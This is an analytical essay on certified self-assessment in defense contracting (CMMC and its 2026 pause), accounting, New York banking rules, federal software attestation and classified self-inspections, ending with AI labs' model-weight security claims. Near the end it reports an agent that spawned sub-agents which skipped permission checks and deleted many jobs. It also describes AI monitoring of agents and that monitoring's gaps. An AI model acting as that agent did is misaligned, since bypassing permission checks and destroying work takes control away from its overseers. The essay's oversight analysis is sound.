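
The department's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements for protecting CUI. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) cites that audit as the reason for the new program, but gives no sample size or failure rate. The audit is evidence that companies broke a promise in their contracts, which makes inflated scores more likely, but it predates the scores and so does not measure the inflation.

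The government's own assessors work for the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the Defense Contract Management Agency. By October 2024, DIBCAC had assessed 357 entities, including the Defense Department's major prime contractors. The department expected 8,350 medium and large companies to need an outside assessment under its new program, so DIBCAC had assessed at most about 4 percent of that group.

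Those 357 were not a random sample either. DIBCAC chooses companies by the importance of their work, by threats and incidents, and at the request of defense leaders. Large prime contractors have security departments that a machine shop lacks, and companies normally get three to six months to prepare, so the results may make the industry look better than it is. Choosing companies after incidents would make it look worse.

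GAO does not compare DIBCAC's results with the scores the same companies had given themselves. That comparison would be the most direct test of self-scoring, and the Defense Department is well placed to make it because both kinds of score go into the same database. Firms that sell compliance services publish surveys of contractors' readiness, but those firms profit from alarming answers, and a survey doesn't test anyone's network.

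One case allows a direct comparison between a contractor's own score and an outside assessment. MorseCorp, a Massachusetts defense contractor, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, a difference of 246 points on a scale that spans 313. MorseCorp did not correct the filed score until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena, according to the Justice Department. The wrong score had been in the database for more than two years. A single case that ended in a settlement doesn't show how large the typical error is.

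### The plan to replace self-attestation

In its 2024 rule, the Department of Defense wrote that it had developed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to move away from a "self-attestation" model. Congress had also told it, in a law for fiscal 2020, to build a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. After about 750 public comments and an internal review of the first version, the department announced a simpler one in November 2021. It added the program to its purchasing rules effective November 10, 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025).

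The program sorts contracts by the sensitivity of the information they involve. The lowest level covers federal contract information, which is unpublished material that the government provides or a contractor produces under a contract.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | Allowed in new contracts during the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year | Yes |
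| 2, self-assessed | CUI that is not defense-related | 110 | The company, every three years | Yes |
| 2, certified | Defense-related CUI | 110 | An accredited outside organization, every three years | No |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 more | DIBCAC, every three years | No |

The Cyber AB, a body under contract to the department, authorizes the private organizations that conduct outside assessments at Level 2. Each organization must first pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems by DIBCAC. A contractor passes if it meets all 110 requirements. It can also get conditional status with 88 points, 80 percent of the total, if the rule allows it to fix the remaining gaps later. It then has 180 days to close them and must pass a second assessment.

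Alder Street's 93 points would clear that mark, but the company would still fail because the rule does not let it postpone the three- and five-point items in the table, except encryption. The office manager would have to start scanning for vulnerabilities, control the USB drives and require a second proof of identity from everyone. Only encryption and the untested plan would then remain, and the score would be 106.

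At every level, the senior official responsible for the company's compliance must also affirm each year that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them. Contracting officers may not award or extend a contract that carries a CMMC requirement without a current affirmation and a passing assessment. Assessments at Levels 2 and 3 happen only every three years, so in the years between, the official must sign based on the company's own checks.

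### The pause of July 2026

The department planned to introduce the program in phases. The first began in November 2025 and introduced mainly self-assessments. The second, due to begin on November 10, 2026, would have made outside certification a common condition of Level 2 contracts.

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase and every later milestone, and ordered a 60-day review. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported that the self-assessments would stay. For now, program managers may require only Level 1 and Level 2 self-assessments, according to the National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. Contracting officers must amend open solicitations that require more. They must also remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts, before the next option period or at the next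 routine modification.

The underlying duties did not change. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* lists the 110 requirements, score filings and annual affirmations among those that continue. The department also promised "select government-led assessments" but did not say how many.

The pause leaves the program with a passing score and few outside checks. Under the 2020 rule, a company needed a score on file to win a contract, but any score would do, so an honest company could report 60 and explain its plans. The first phase of CMMC made a passing score a condition of award but still let companies calculate their own. A company that scores itself at 80 has a stronger reason than before to give itself the eight more points it needs to pass. CMMC was meant to bar contractors with defense-related CUI from assessing themselves, but they can now do so.

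By early September the department had received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, totaling more than 10,000 pages, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Over half of the respondents supported the pause, which is unsurprising since many of them would have had to pay for the assessments. Seven years after setting out to replace self-attestation, the department asked in its request about "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government.

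In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on November 18, eight days after the second phase was due to begin.

### Cost and the supply of assessors

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, justified the pause by citing "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", MeriTalk reported. She argued that these were driving small businesses and new entrants out of defense work.

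The cost estimates vary widely because they measure different things. The department estimated that an assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration cited total compliance costs approaching $600,000 for a single company, and said that more than 100,000 small businesses were affected. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company said at the November hearing that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the outside assessor and any repairs needed to pass.

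Much of the cost in the higher figures probably comes from meeting requirements that the contract clause already imposed. A company that deserves a score of 110 should have few repairs to make before an assessor arrives. Large repair bills are therefore a reason to doubt self-assessment, at least among companies that already hold CUI. The objection is much stronger for newcomers to defense work, because the whole bill is new to them, and for small companies, because they have fewer sales over which to spread it.

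The worry about having enough assessors is easier to test. At the end of 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. Another 14 organizations had passed their own DIBCAC assessment but lacked authorization, and 14 more were waiting for theirs. The 2024 rule forecast 135 outside assessments in the first year, rising to 4,452 in the fourth. That fourth-year total is about 48 assessments for each of the 92 authorized organizations, or nearly one a week.

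But the forecasts add up to only 7,512 assessments over four years, fewer than the 8,350 medium and large companies that need outside assessment. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defense industrial base. If they made up the same share of the companies that need outside assessment, the total would be about 33,000. Each company would need an assessment every three years, so each of the 92 organizations would have to do about 120 a year. A serious backlog was likely unless many more assessors entered the business, and the pause gives them less reason to do so.

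In March 2026, GAO criticized the department for having no documented plan for this risk. Officials told GAO that they could waive assessments where necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose of verifying compliance, and the department agreed to assess the risks and plan for them. Four months later, the department suspended the second phase for everyone, a much broader step than granting waivers.

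In its response to the department, the Cyber AB defended private-sector assessment as "the converse of bureaucracy". It has an interest in this view, since it exists because of the program. But it also supported reducing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the rules, which would help contractors while keeping outside assessment.

Davies makes a different criticism, that the program relies too much on assessments at a single point in time. She is right that a network can change a great deal in three years. The criticism applies equally to the self-assessments the department kept, which at Level 2 are also due every three years.

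Small contractors had a more useful complaint about how information is marked. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, testified that agencies and prime contractors mark too much as CUI. Her suppliers of specialized work such as heat treatment need whole engineering drawings, because removing the sensitive parts would also remove details they need. If those suppliers can't meet the cybersecurity requirements, she may lose them. Clearer marking would reduce the number of companies that need an assessment, and the rest could still be checked properly. Lyndon Lattie, who had received the $200,000 quote, said the department's task force had reached the same view of marking. He opposed lowering the standard.

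### Settlements over untrue claims

The Defense Department inspected few contractors, but the Justice Department pursued some under the False Claims Act, a civil law against making false claims for government payment.

| Company | Announced | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorseCorp | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Missing security measures and a wrong score left uncorrected |
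| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | An internal system that lacked required protections, used for work on 29 contracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Poor security at a research lab, and a score of 98 that did not describe a real system |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Missing security plans and protections, unsuitable cloud storage and inaccurate assessments |

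Whistleblowers brought all three of the 2025 cases. A former director of engineering brought the Raytheon case, and two former members of the university's cybersecurity team brought the Georgia Tech case. Their jobs let them learn things that an outsider could not learn from the score.

The ILC case, which the Justice Department announced on November 3, covered contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not identify any specific cyberattack or data breach. If the allegations were right, the companies broke the security terms of their contracts and the government paid their false claims from January 2018 to October 2024. For substantial parts of that time, the companies allegedly had no proper security plans, which are required for a valid score.

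The four settlements show that contractors risk punishment for false scores even without a breach, but they can't show how common false scores are, because the government only hears about the companies that somebody exposes. Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* predicts that the risk of punishment will continue during the pause. Contractors' lawyers might argue that the government can't care much about requirements it has stopped checking. The department weakened that argument by keeping the requirements and the self-assessments in force.

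### How the classified scheme differs

A cleared company's senior management official (SMO) certifies that an inspection took place and that the company took appropriate corrective action, while the official who signs the CMMC affirmation states that the company meets a fixed list of requirements. If Alder Street affirmed compliance while employees could plug in any USB drive, a prosecutor could show that the statement was false by pointing to the specific requirement it violated. The SMO's certificate doesn't list specific requirements that a prosecutor could use in this way.

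Between visits, the department can also look up which contractors report 110 and which report 40, and use the scores to choose whom to assess. DCSA, by contrast, may not see a company's self-inspection findings until its next security review. But companies have reason to inflate a score they expect the government to use against them. An FSO may find it easier to be frank in a self-inspection report because it stays in the company's files at first.

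The legal risks also differ, because a plaintiff can connect a false score to a payment much more easily than it can a false self-inspection certificate. A CUI contractor's security duties are terms of the contracts it bills under, and a current affirmation is now a condition of winning many of them.

A cleared company can lose its clearance, but a machine shop that holds a few drawings containing controlled unclassified information (CUI) doesn't need one. The shop can file its own score and may never meet a government assessor.

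## Certified self-assessment in accounting, banking, software and federal agencies

Only one lawsuit has allowed a direct comparison between a defense contractor's own cybersecurity score and an outsider's. Better evidence exists in other fields where an official must sign the organization's self-assessment. The table describes four of them.

| Who assesses itself | Who signs | What the signer states | Who checks |
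|---|---|---|---|
| Companies listed on US stock markets | Chief executive and chief financial officer | That the financial reports are accurate, alongside managers' verdict on the company's financial controls | An independent auditor, but for the controls only at larger companies |
| Banks, insurers and other financial firms licensed in New York | Highest-ranking executive and the security chief | Material compliance with the state's cybersecurity rule, or a list of the sections the firm broke | The state regulator, through examinations |
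| Software suppliers to federal agencies, until January 2026 | Chief executive or an authorized employee | That the supplier follows certain secure development practices | Nobody, as a matter of routine |
| Federal agencies that handle classified information | A senior agency official | What the agency's own inspections found, with numbers | The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), at a few agencies a year, and inspectors general |

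### Listed companies with and without an auditor

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts, and to report publicly every year on whether they work. For example, managers might find that a bookkeeper can both add a supplier to the payment system and approve its invoices, which would let her invent a supplier and pay herself. Section 404(b) requires the company's independent auditor to give an opinion on the controls too. The two top executives certify the financial reports, and an executive who willfully certifies a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years.

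The work cost far more than most people expected. *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* (Gates and Leuschner, 2007) summarizes a RAND review that found qualified support for the view that the act had hurt small firms, at least at first. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) under $75 million from the auditor's opinion on controls, according to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013). Managers of exempt companies must still assess the controls, and the executives must still sign.

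The exemption makes it possible to estimate what the auditor adds. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated the exemption's benefits and costs in dollars for 2007 to 2014. To estimate the savings, they compared the growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003, before any company needed the auditor's opinion on its controls, to 2014 (freewritings.law, 2018). For example, if fees had doubled at the larger, non-exempt companies and risen by half at the exempt ones, the difference would be a rough measure of what the extra audit work cost.

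| Effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Audit fees that exempt companies saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance at companies that misreported their controls and left the weaknesses unfixed | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that came late because companies had not disclosed weak controls | $935 million |

The $719 million is a real loss and is nearly twice the savings. The other cost should not be added to it, because the share prices would have fallen anyway once investors learned of the weaknesses. The delay mostly moved money from people who bought the shares in the meantime to people who sold them.

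The savings estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the staff time that companies would have spent preparing for the auditor. GAO has found that such internal costs are hard to separate from ordinary spending. The costs are uncertain because the researchers had to infer which companies had undisclosed weaknesses. Exempt companies are also smaller, and their fees might have grown more slowly for reasons unrelated to the exemption. I trust the direction of the result much more than the exact ratio.

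The direction matters for contractors because executives signed at both exempt and non-exempt companies, under the same criminal law. Exempt companies also still had an auditor examining their accounts who might have noticed bad controls, yet some misreported their controls. The senior management official (SMO) of a cleared contractor has less reason to be careful, since the ordinary false-statement law carries a maximum of five years in prison and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) visits about every 32 months.

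The study also helps explain why exemptions are popular. Every exempt company saved on fees, while the losses fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported. A typical small company is therefore better off without the auditor, and its managers can honestly complain about the expense. Audit costs are higher for small companies in proportion to their size, according to GAO. Supporters of the auditor's role argued that audits would become cheaper and better at detecting weaknesses as auditors and companies gained experience, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The Securities and Exchange Commission nevertheless extended the exemption in 2020 to many companies with annual revenue under $100 million.

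In 2013, GAO more modestly recommended that the Commission consider requiring companies to disclose whether they had obtained an auditor's opinion on their controls. Investors would then at least know whether an auditor had checked a company's claims about its controls.

### New York's two forms

The New York Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers, mortgage companies, money transmitters and virtual currency businesses. Its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, requires a yearly filing about the firm's compliance. In an early text of the rule, NYDFS wrote that senior management must take cybersecurity seriously, be responsible for the program and file the certification.

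Under the first version, a firm that discovered any noncompliance during the year could not certify, however minor the problem and however quickly the firm fixed it, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*. Almost any large firm will find something wrong in a year, so executives had to choose between filing nothing and certifying falsely.

An amendment that took effect on November 1, 2023 added a second form, according to ComplianceForge, a company that sells compliance products. By April 15 each year, a firm must now file one of two documents:

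- a certification that it materially complied with the rule during the previous year;
- an acknowledgment of noncompliance, which identifies every section that the firm materially broke, describes how and how badly, and gives a date for the repairs or confirms that they are complete.

The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign the certification. At a firm without a security chief, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs in that person's place. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed* explains to the association's member insurance agents that someone who holds both jobs signs twice. Most members have no security chief, so the second signature will often add little. A small cleared contractor has the same problem when its office manager fills both security posts.

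Firms must also keep the documents that support the filing for five years, whereas a contractor must keep its self-inspection reports only until DCSA completes its next review.

Alder Street Optics, the invented lens maker, left a safe combination unchanged for three months, and DCSA could not learn of it from the company's certificate. On a New York form, the president would have had to decide whether the lapse was material. If it was, he would have had to identify the rule the company had broken and describe the breach. If he decided it was not, he would have signed a judgment that an examiner could later dispute.

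According to Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification*, a false statement to the department is grounds for legal action in its own right, separate from any security failure, and the person who certified it could be personally liable. The department has used examinations and consent orders (negotiated settlements with a regulator) to make clear that it expects documents to support each certification.

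The arrangement's weak point is that executives have little incentive to choose the second form, an acknowledgment of noncompliance, because it gives the regulator a signed list of violations that remain punishable. An executive with a borderline case can avoid it by deciding that the breach was not "material", a term that leaves room for argument. Allowing firms to admit noncompliance will improve accuracy only if firms that do so are treated better than firms whose violations an examiner finds.

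The effect of the signature is also hard to measure, because New York has no comparison group like accounting's exempt companies, which sign under the same rule as similar firms but without the same outside check. If many firms chose the acknowledgment in 2024, its first year, some of the earlier certificates were probably wrong. The number of firms that did so would be a low estimate of those errors, because the amendment also made certification easier by overlooking minor breaches.

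### The software form that lasted less than two years

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network management software, which many federal agencies had installed. The attack led the government to ask software suppliers how they build their products. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14028, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created the Secure Software Development Attestation Form, according to Mondaq. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as meant to standardize how the government evaluates its software suppliers.

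Software suppliers attested that they followed certain practices from NIST SP 800-218, a guide to secure software development. Agencies had to obtain this attestation before using the software, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate*. They could not buy from a supplier that could not attest, CyberScoop reported. The process began operating across the government in 2024.

A supplier with doubts about one practice thus risked losing federal sales if it answered honestly, and it knew that an outsider was unlikely to check its answer. In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered changes to federal purchasing rules that would have had CISA test a sample of the attestations against supporting evidence. President Trump removed that instruction in June 2025. According to Mondaq, many in industry took the removal as a sign that the administration disliked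 the form.

On January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement altogether. It argued in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) that the policy "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their needs, and neglected insecure hardware.

The word "unproven" is fair, because a form that nobody routinely checks produces no evidence of whether its answers are true. But OMB cited no evidence that suppliers had attested falsely or that the form had failed to improve their products. The complaint about hardware is a reason to extend the policy rather than abandon it. The complaint about burden is stronger, since suppliers had to do the paperwork whether or not anyone read it.

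Agencies must still keep inventories of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking them. They may keep using the form, which Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes as a discretionary resource. They may also write contracts that let them request a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. OMB told each agency to "validate provider security", which is harder than collecting signatures. An agency without specialists to do this will probably ask suppliers for a statement anyway, perhaps on its own form. Morrison Foerster (2026) expected the ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for suppliers.

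Six months later, the Defense Department instead suspended most outside assessments of contractors' cybersecurity and kept the self-assessments. In both cases the objection was largely about cost, and the government acted without first measuring how accurate the signed statements were.

### Agencies that inspect themselves

The contractors' self-inspection is most similar to the one that federal agencies must carry out, also at least once a year, on their own handling of classified information. The senior agency official who directs it chooses the method, but eCFR's *Self-Inspections* is stricter than the rules for contractors. The sample of classified documents must be large enough "to enable a credible assessment", and the reviewers must know the marking rules. The official must then report to ISOO what the agency has done or plans to do about any errors, along with the number of documents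 reviewed and the number of errors of each type, neither of which a contractor's certificate includes.

ISOO also inspects some agencies itself, so its results can be set beside theirs. ISOO's *Report to the President* for fiscal 2016 gives both.

| Who reviewed the documents | Number of documents | What counted as a fault | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies | 89,250 | Failing to identify the person who classified the document | 23% |
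| Agencies | 82,882 | Failing to list the sources, where there were several | 29% |
| ISOO, in full reviews of four agencies | 752 | Any marking error | 48% |
| ISOO, in follow-up visits to five agencies | 238 | Any marking error | Just over 60% |

The rows count different things, so they don't show that the agencies missed about half of the faults. If the agencies' two rules applied to the same documents, between 29 and 52 percent would have broken at least one of them, depending on how much the failures overlapped. ISOO's 48 percent is within that range. ISOO also counted faults that neither of the agencies' figures covers, most often missing portion markings, the labels that show how secret each paragraph is. It visited only a few agencies, including the four in the third row, which had fairly strong programs.

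The figures therefore do not show that agencies understated their errors. ISOO could find out whether they did by drawing part of its sample from documents an agency had already reviewed and counting the errors the agency's reviewers had missed.

Some agencies did find their own faults. One that ISOO visited in fiscal 2016 had identified problems with its document markings and its use of classification guides. Others gave ISOO wrong answers. In fiscal 2015, 56.5 percent of agencies reported that they had classified contracts, but ISOO knew of several more that did. The question was new that year, and some officials may have misunderstood it. In fiscal 2024 an agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but inspectors found that most were replies to emails or forwarded messages, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).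 The overcount did not make the agency look better, so it was more likely careless than deliberate.

Inspectors general, who work inside agencies but are not responsible for the programs they audit, provide a second check. A law against excessive classification required them to evaluate their agencies. CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) covers 13 inspectors general. In 2013, ten of them found problems with their agency's self-inspections, including how it picked documents and how often it reviewed its programs. The agencies made corrections, but in 2016 ten of the 13 inspectors general still found problems. The first such audit at the Justice Department found an average of more than two errors per classified document, according to Courthouse News.

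### Finding a fault and fixing it

The evidence shows more clearly whether agencies correct weaknesses than whether their self-inspections are accurate. In fiscal 2015, 43.5 percent of agencies did not report steps to correct every weakness they had identified, and in fiscal 2016, 47.8 percent did not. One agency that ISOO visited in 2016 had found that the vast majority of the relevant staff were not being rated on their handling of classified information, although the rules require it, and had done nothing about it.

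Agencies did little better with faults that ISOO found. When inspectors returned to five agencies two years after a full review, the agencies had dealt with only 46 percent of the findings. The best had dealt with 67 percent and the worst with 31 percent. The return visits got the attention of agency leaders, who said they were acting on the open findings. ISOO hoped that agencies would do more after a first review if they expected a second.

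An SMO's statement about corrective action is a stronger commitment than agencies make, since agencies only have to report what they have done or plan to do. But agencies had to list both their faults and the remedies, so ISOO learned that they were leaving faults uncorrected. DCSA cannot learn this from a contractor's certificate.

Requiring a detailed report did lead more agencies to set up self-inspection programs. In the decade before the 2009 executive order that introduced the requirement, a third of the agencies that ISOO visited had no program and another third had a very weak one. By fiscal 2015 all agencies reported that they had one. ISOO confirmed on its visits that some programs were very strong, though for most agencies the evidence is their own report.

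ISOO's outside checks have been less steady than the duty to report. Starting in 2019, it focused its visits on fewer subjects, partly to save money, and in fiscal 2020 it waived the usual self-inspection form. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Information Security Oversight Office* (2024), which covers January 2021 to June 2023, found that the office had replaced on-site visits with targeted reviews of classification guides. The office had no written policy explaining the change and no written method for measuring whether its monitoring worked. Managers blamed a shortage of resources.

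ISOO inspected five agencies on site in fiscal 2024 and found errors in 34 percent of the 161 documents it reviewed. The rate was 48 percent in 2016, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the agencies were different and the 2024 sample averaged only 32 documents per agency. Four of the five agencies also could not prove that all their officials with authority to classify new information had completed their yearly training. In 2016, 68 percent of agencies with such officials reported that all of them were trained. The two findings are eight years apart and only five agencies were inspected, but the comparison suggests that some agencies could not have supported their 2016 reports with records.

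### Where the four schemes agree and differ

None of the four cases tests the effect of a signature by itself, because none compares similar organizations that did and did not sign. The accounting study comes closest to measuring accuracy, but it measures the auditor's effect. The change among federal agencies after 2009 shows that a duty to report can make organizations start inspecting themselves, but not that they inspect well.

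Some small companies misreported their controls even though their executives could be imprisoned for false reports, and inspectors general kept finding faults in self-inspections that agencies had already tried to improve. In both settings, weaknesses also went unrepaired. New York's rule and the software form add little evidence because there is no public measure of how many of their signed statements were true.

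The schemes differ most in what happens to an organization that reports bad news. A listed company can report that its controls are ineffective, though investors may punish it. A New York firm can acknowledge noncompliance and give its regulator a list of violations. A software supplier that could not attest lost the sale. Federal agencies risked the least, as none of the 13 inspectors general reported that their agency had imposed sanctions for poor classification decisions or noncompliance.

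Low stakes probably made agencies more candid, but probably also help explain why so many faults stayed open. A heavy penalty, however, gives the signer a reason to find less or to call a serious fault minor. Outside checks can weaken that incentive by making it riskier to leave a fault out of the report.

Like the software form, the contractors' certificate has no version for an SMO whose company has not finished its repairs. New York's regulator faced much the same problem with its original certificate and solved part of it by adding a second form.

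## What AI developers now state about the security of model weights

Each year a bank in New York must either certify that it followed the state's cybersecurity rule or list the parts it broke. AI developers have far more freedom over what they tell the public about the security of their model weights. They publish most of this information in their own safety frameworks, which set out what a company plans to do as its models become more capable, and in their own reports on the risks of particular models. Several laws now apply to these documents. Outsiders have examined parts of them but, as far as the public record shows, not the parts about weights.

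### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, is the usual yardstick. It identifies 38 ways to attack weights, grades attackers by the people, time and money they could put into one operation, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A developer reaches a level if its defenses would probably defeat attackers of the corresponding grade.

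| Level | Attackers it should defeat | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
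| SL5 | The same states when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also recommended controls for each level, but it defined the levels by the attackers a company can withstand, which makes them hard to certify. Anyone can quickly check whether a safe has a new combination. An executive who certified SL4 would be predicting how the company would fare against a foreign intelligence service. To check that claim, someone would have to judge the company's defenses, ideally by hiring skilled people to attack them.

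Later work has extended the scheme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for AI data centers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, which suggests that he doesn't expect companies to reach it alone. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar levels to the know-how behind the models. An employee can give away a training method in a short conversation, so limits on copying files protect know-how much less well than they protect weights.

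Developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights. Outside estimates are informed guesses. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described a fictional leading developer as being at SL2 in early 2026 and working toward SL3.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on rud.is, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop state hackers using novel attacks. Anthropic can speak with authority only about its own defenses, but its admission about them is fairly credible because it brings the company no commercial benefit.

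### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic introduced its current security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two sets of measures, one to make the model harder to misuse and one to protect its weights from theft.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that ASL-3 protects weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It named three groups that the standard does not cover:

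- state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company;
- about ten other organizations with state-level resources and the ability to develop new kinds of attack;
- "sophisticated insiders".

The company then listed ten controls, several of them specific enough for an outsider to check. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights. Only software Anthropic has approved in advance can run on employees' devices. Users of privileged accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved networks, even if the sender has a valid password or token.

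Another control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The weights of a large model fill several terabytes. The actual limit is not public, but at 100 megabits per second, copying two terabytes would take about 44 hours, long enough for somebody to notice.

This list commits Anthropic to more detail than a cleared contractor's annual certificate does, since the senior management official (SMO) doesn't have to name any controls. But the public can't see how well the controls work. According to rud.is, Anthropic repeated the list in August and blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls, without identifying which six. Hiding weaknesses from thieves is reasonable, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether an exception to a control is small or large.

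Anthropic also wrote in February that it had "attempted to broadly align" its program with established standards, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. That is a weaker claim than having passed an audit against those standards, and an ordinary corporate audit may not test the controls on weights.

Anthropic's current framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, recommends more for the industry than Anthropic commits to doing itself. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can substitute for the scarce experts now needed to create new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research and much fuller logging of its internal work. It says it cannot commit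 to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing, but a less convincing reason not to promise better security, because a company can improve its security without stopping work. The cost and the delay to its researchers would still put it at some disadvantage.

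### The insiders left out

The exclusion of insiders matters most for a comparison with cleared contractors, which must run programs to detect insider threats. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans that included a structured insider threat program and fake weights to bait thieves. Its standard then excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, the company widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders generally and anyone a state has compromised, according to the changelog in Anthropic (2026).

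The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic's definition depends on access, not skill. It covers any insider who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't mention the insider's employer, so it may also cover staff at the cloud companies that run Claude. Anthropic therefore makes no claim in the standard about the people best placed to steal the weights, such as an employee with the kind of access that Peter Williams had at Trenchant.

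Anthropic explained the change by saying that its main worry was many people using a model without safeguards to make biological weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing the weights do not much affect the risk. But a single employee who published the weights would give everyone a copy without safeguards, so the company's reasoning applies better to a thief who keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer.

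Developers can still have controls against a threat that the standard excludes. For example, the second approval and the hourly login hinder a dishonest engineer as well as an outside hacker. Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, every developer have controls that even its chief executive can't get around.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, have become another kind of insider. Anthropic uses other AI models to review records of what its agents do. According to rud.is, this monitoring covers all of some internal traffic and as little as 0.02 percent of other traffic. In one case, an employee whose use of AI fell outside the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out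 because of the deletions. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Who approves the account, and who checks it

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its specialists write a draft and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Afterwards, the report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company. Both must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks.

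So two named officeholders take responsibility for the whole document, which is more than an SMO does for the self-inspection report. But they approve a company publication under a voluntary policy, and don't certify to a government that the second approval or the network limit worked all year.

The policy provides for outside checks, with limits:

- An outside reviewer must read the full report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and if the public version leaves out information a researcher would need to judge the risk.
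- The trust may ask for an outside review at other times. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary.
- About once a year, an outside firm must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic writes that this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

The yearly review should establish whether the company published its reports and informed its board, but it need not establish whether anyone could copy the weights. A DCSA inspector would learn about as much by checking only that a self-inspection report was on file.

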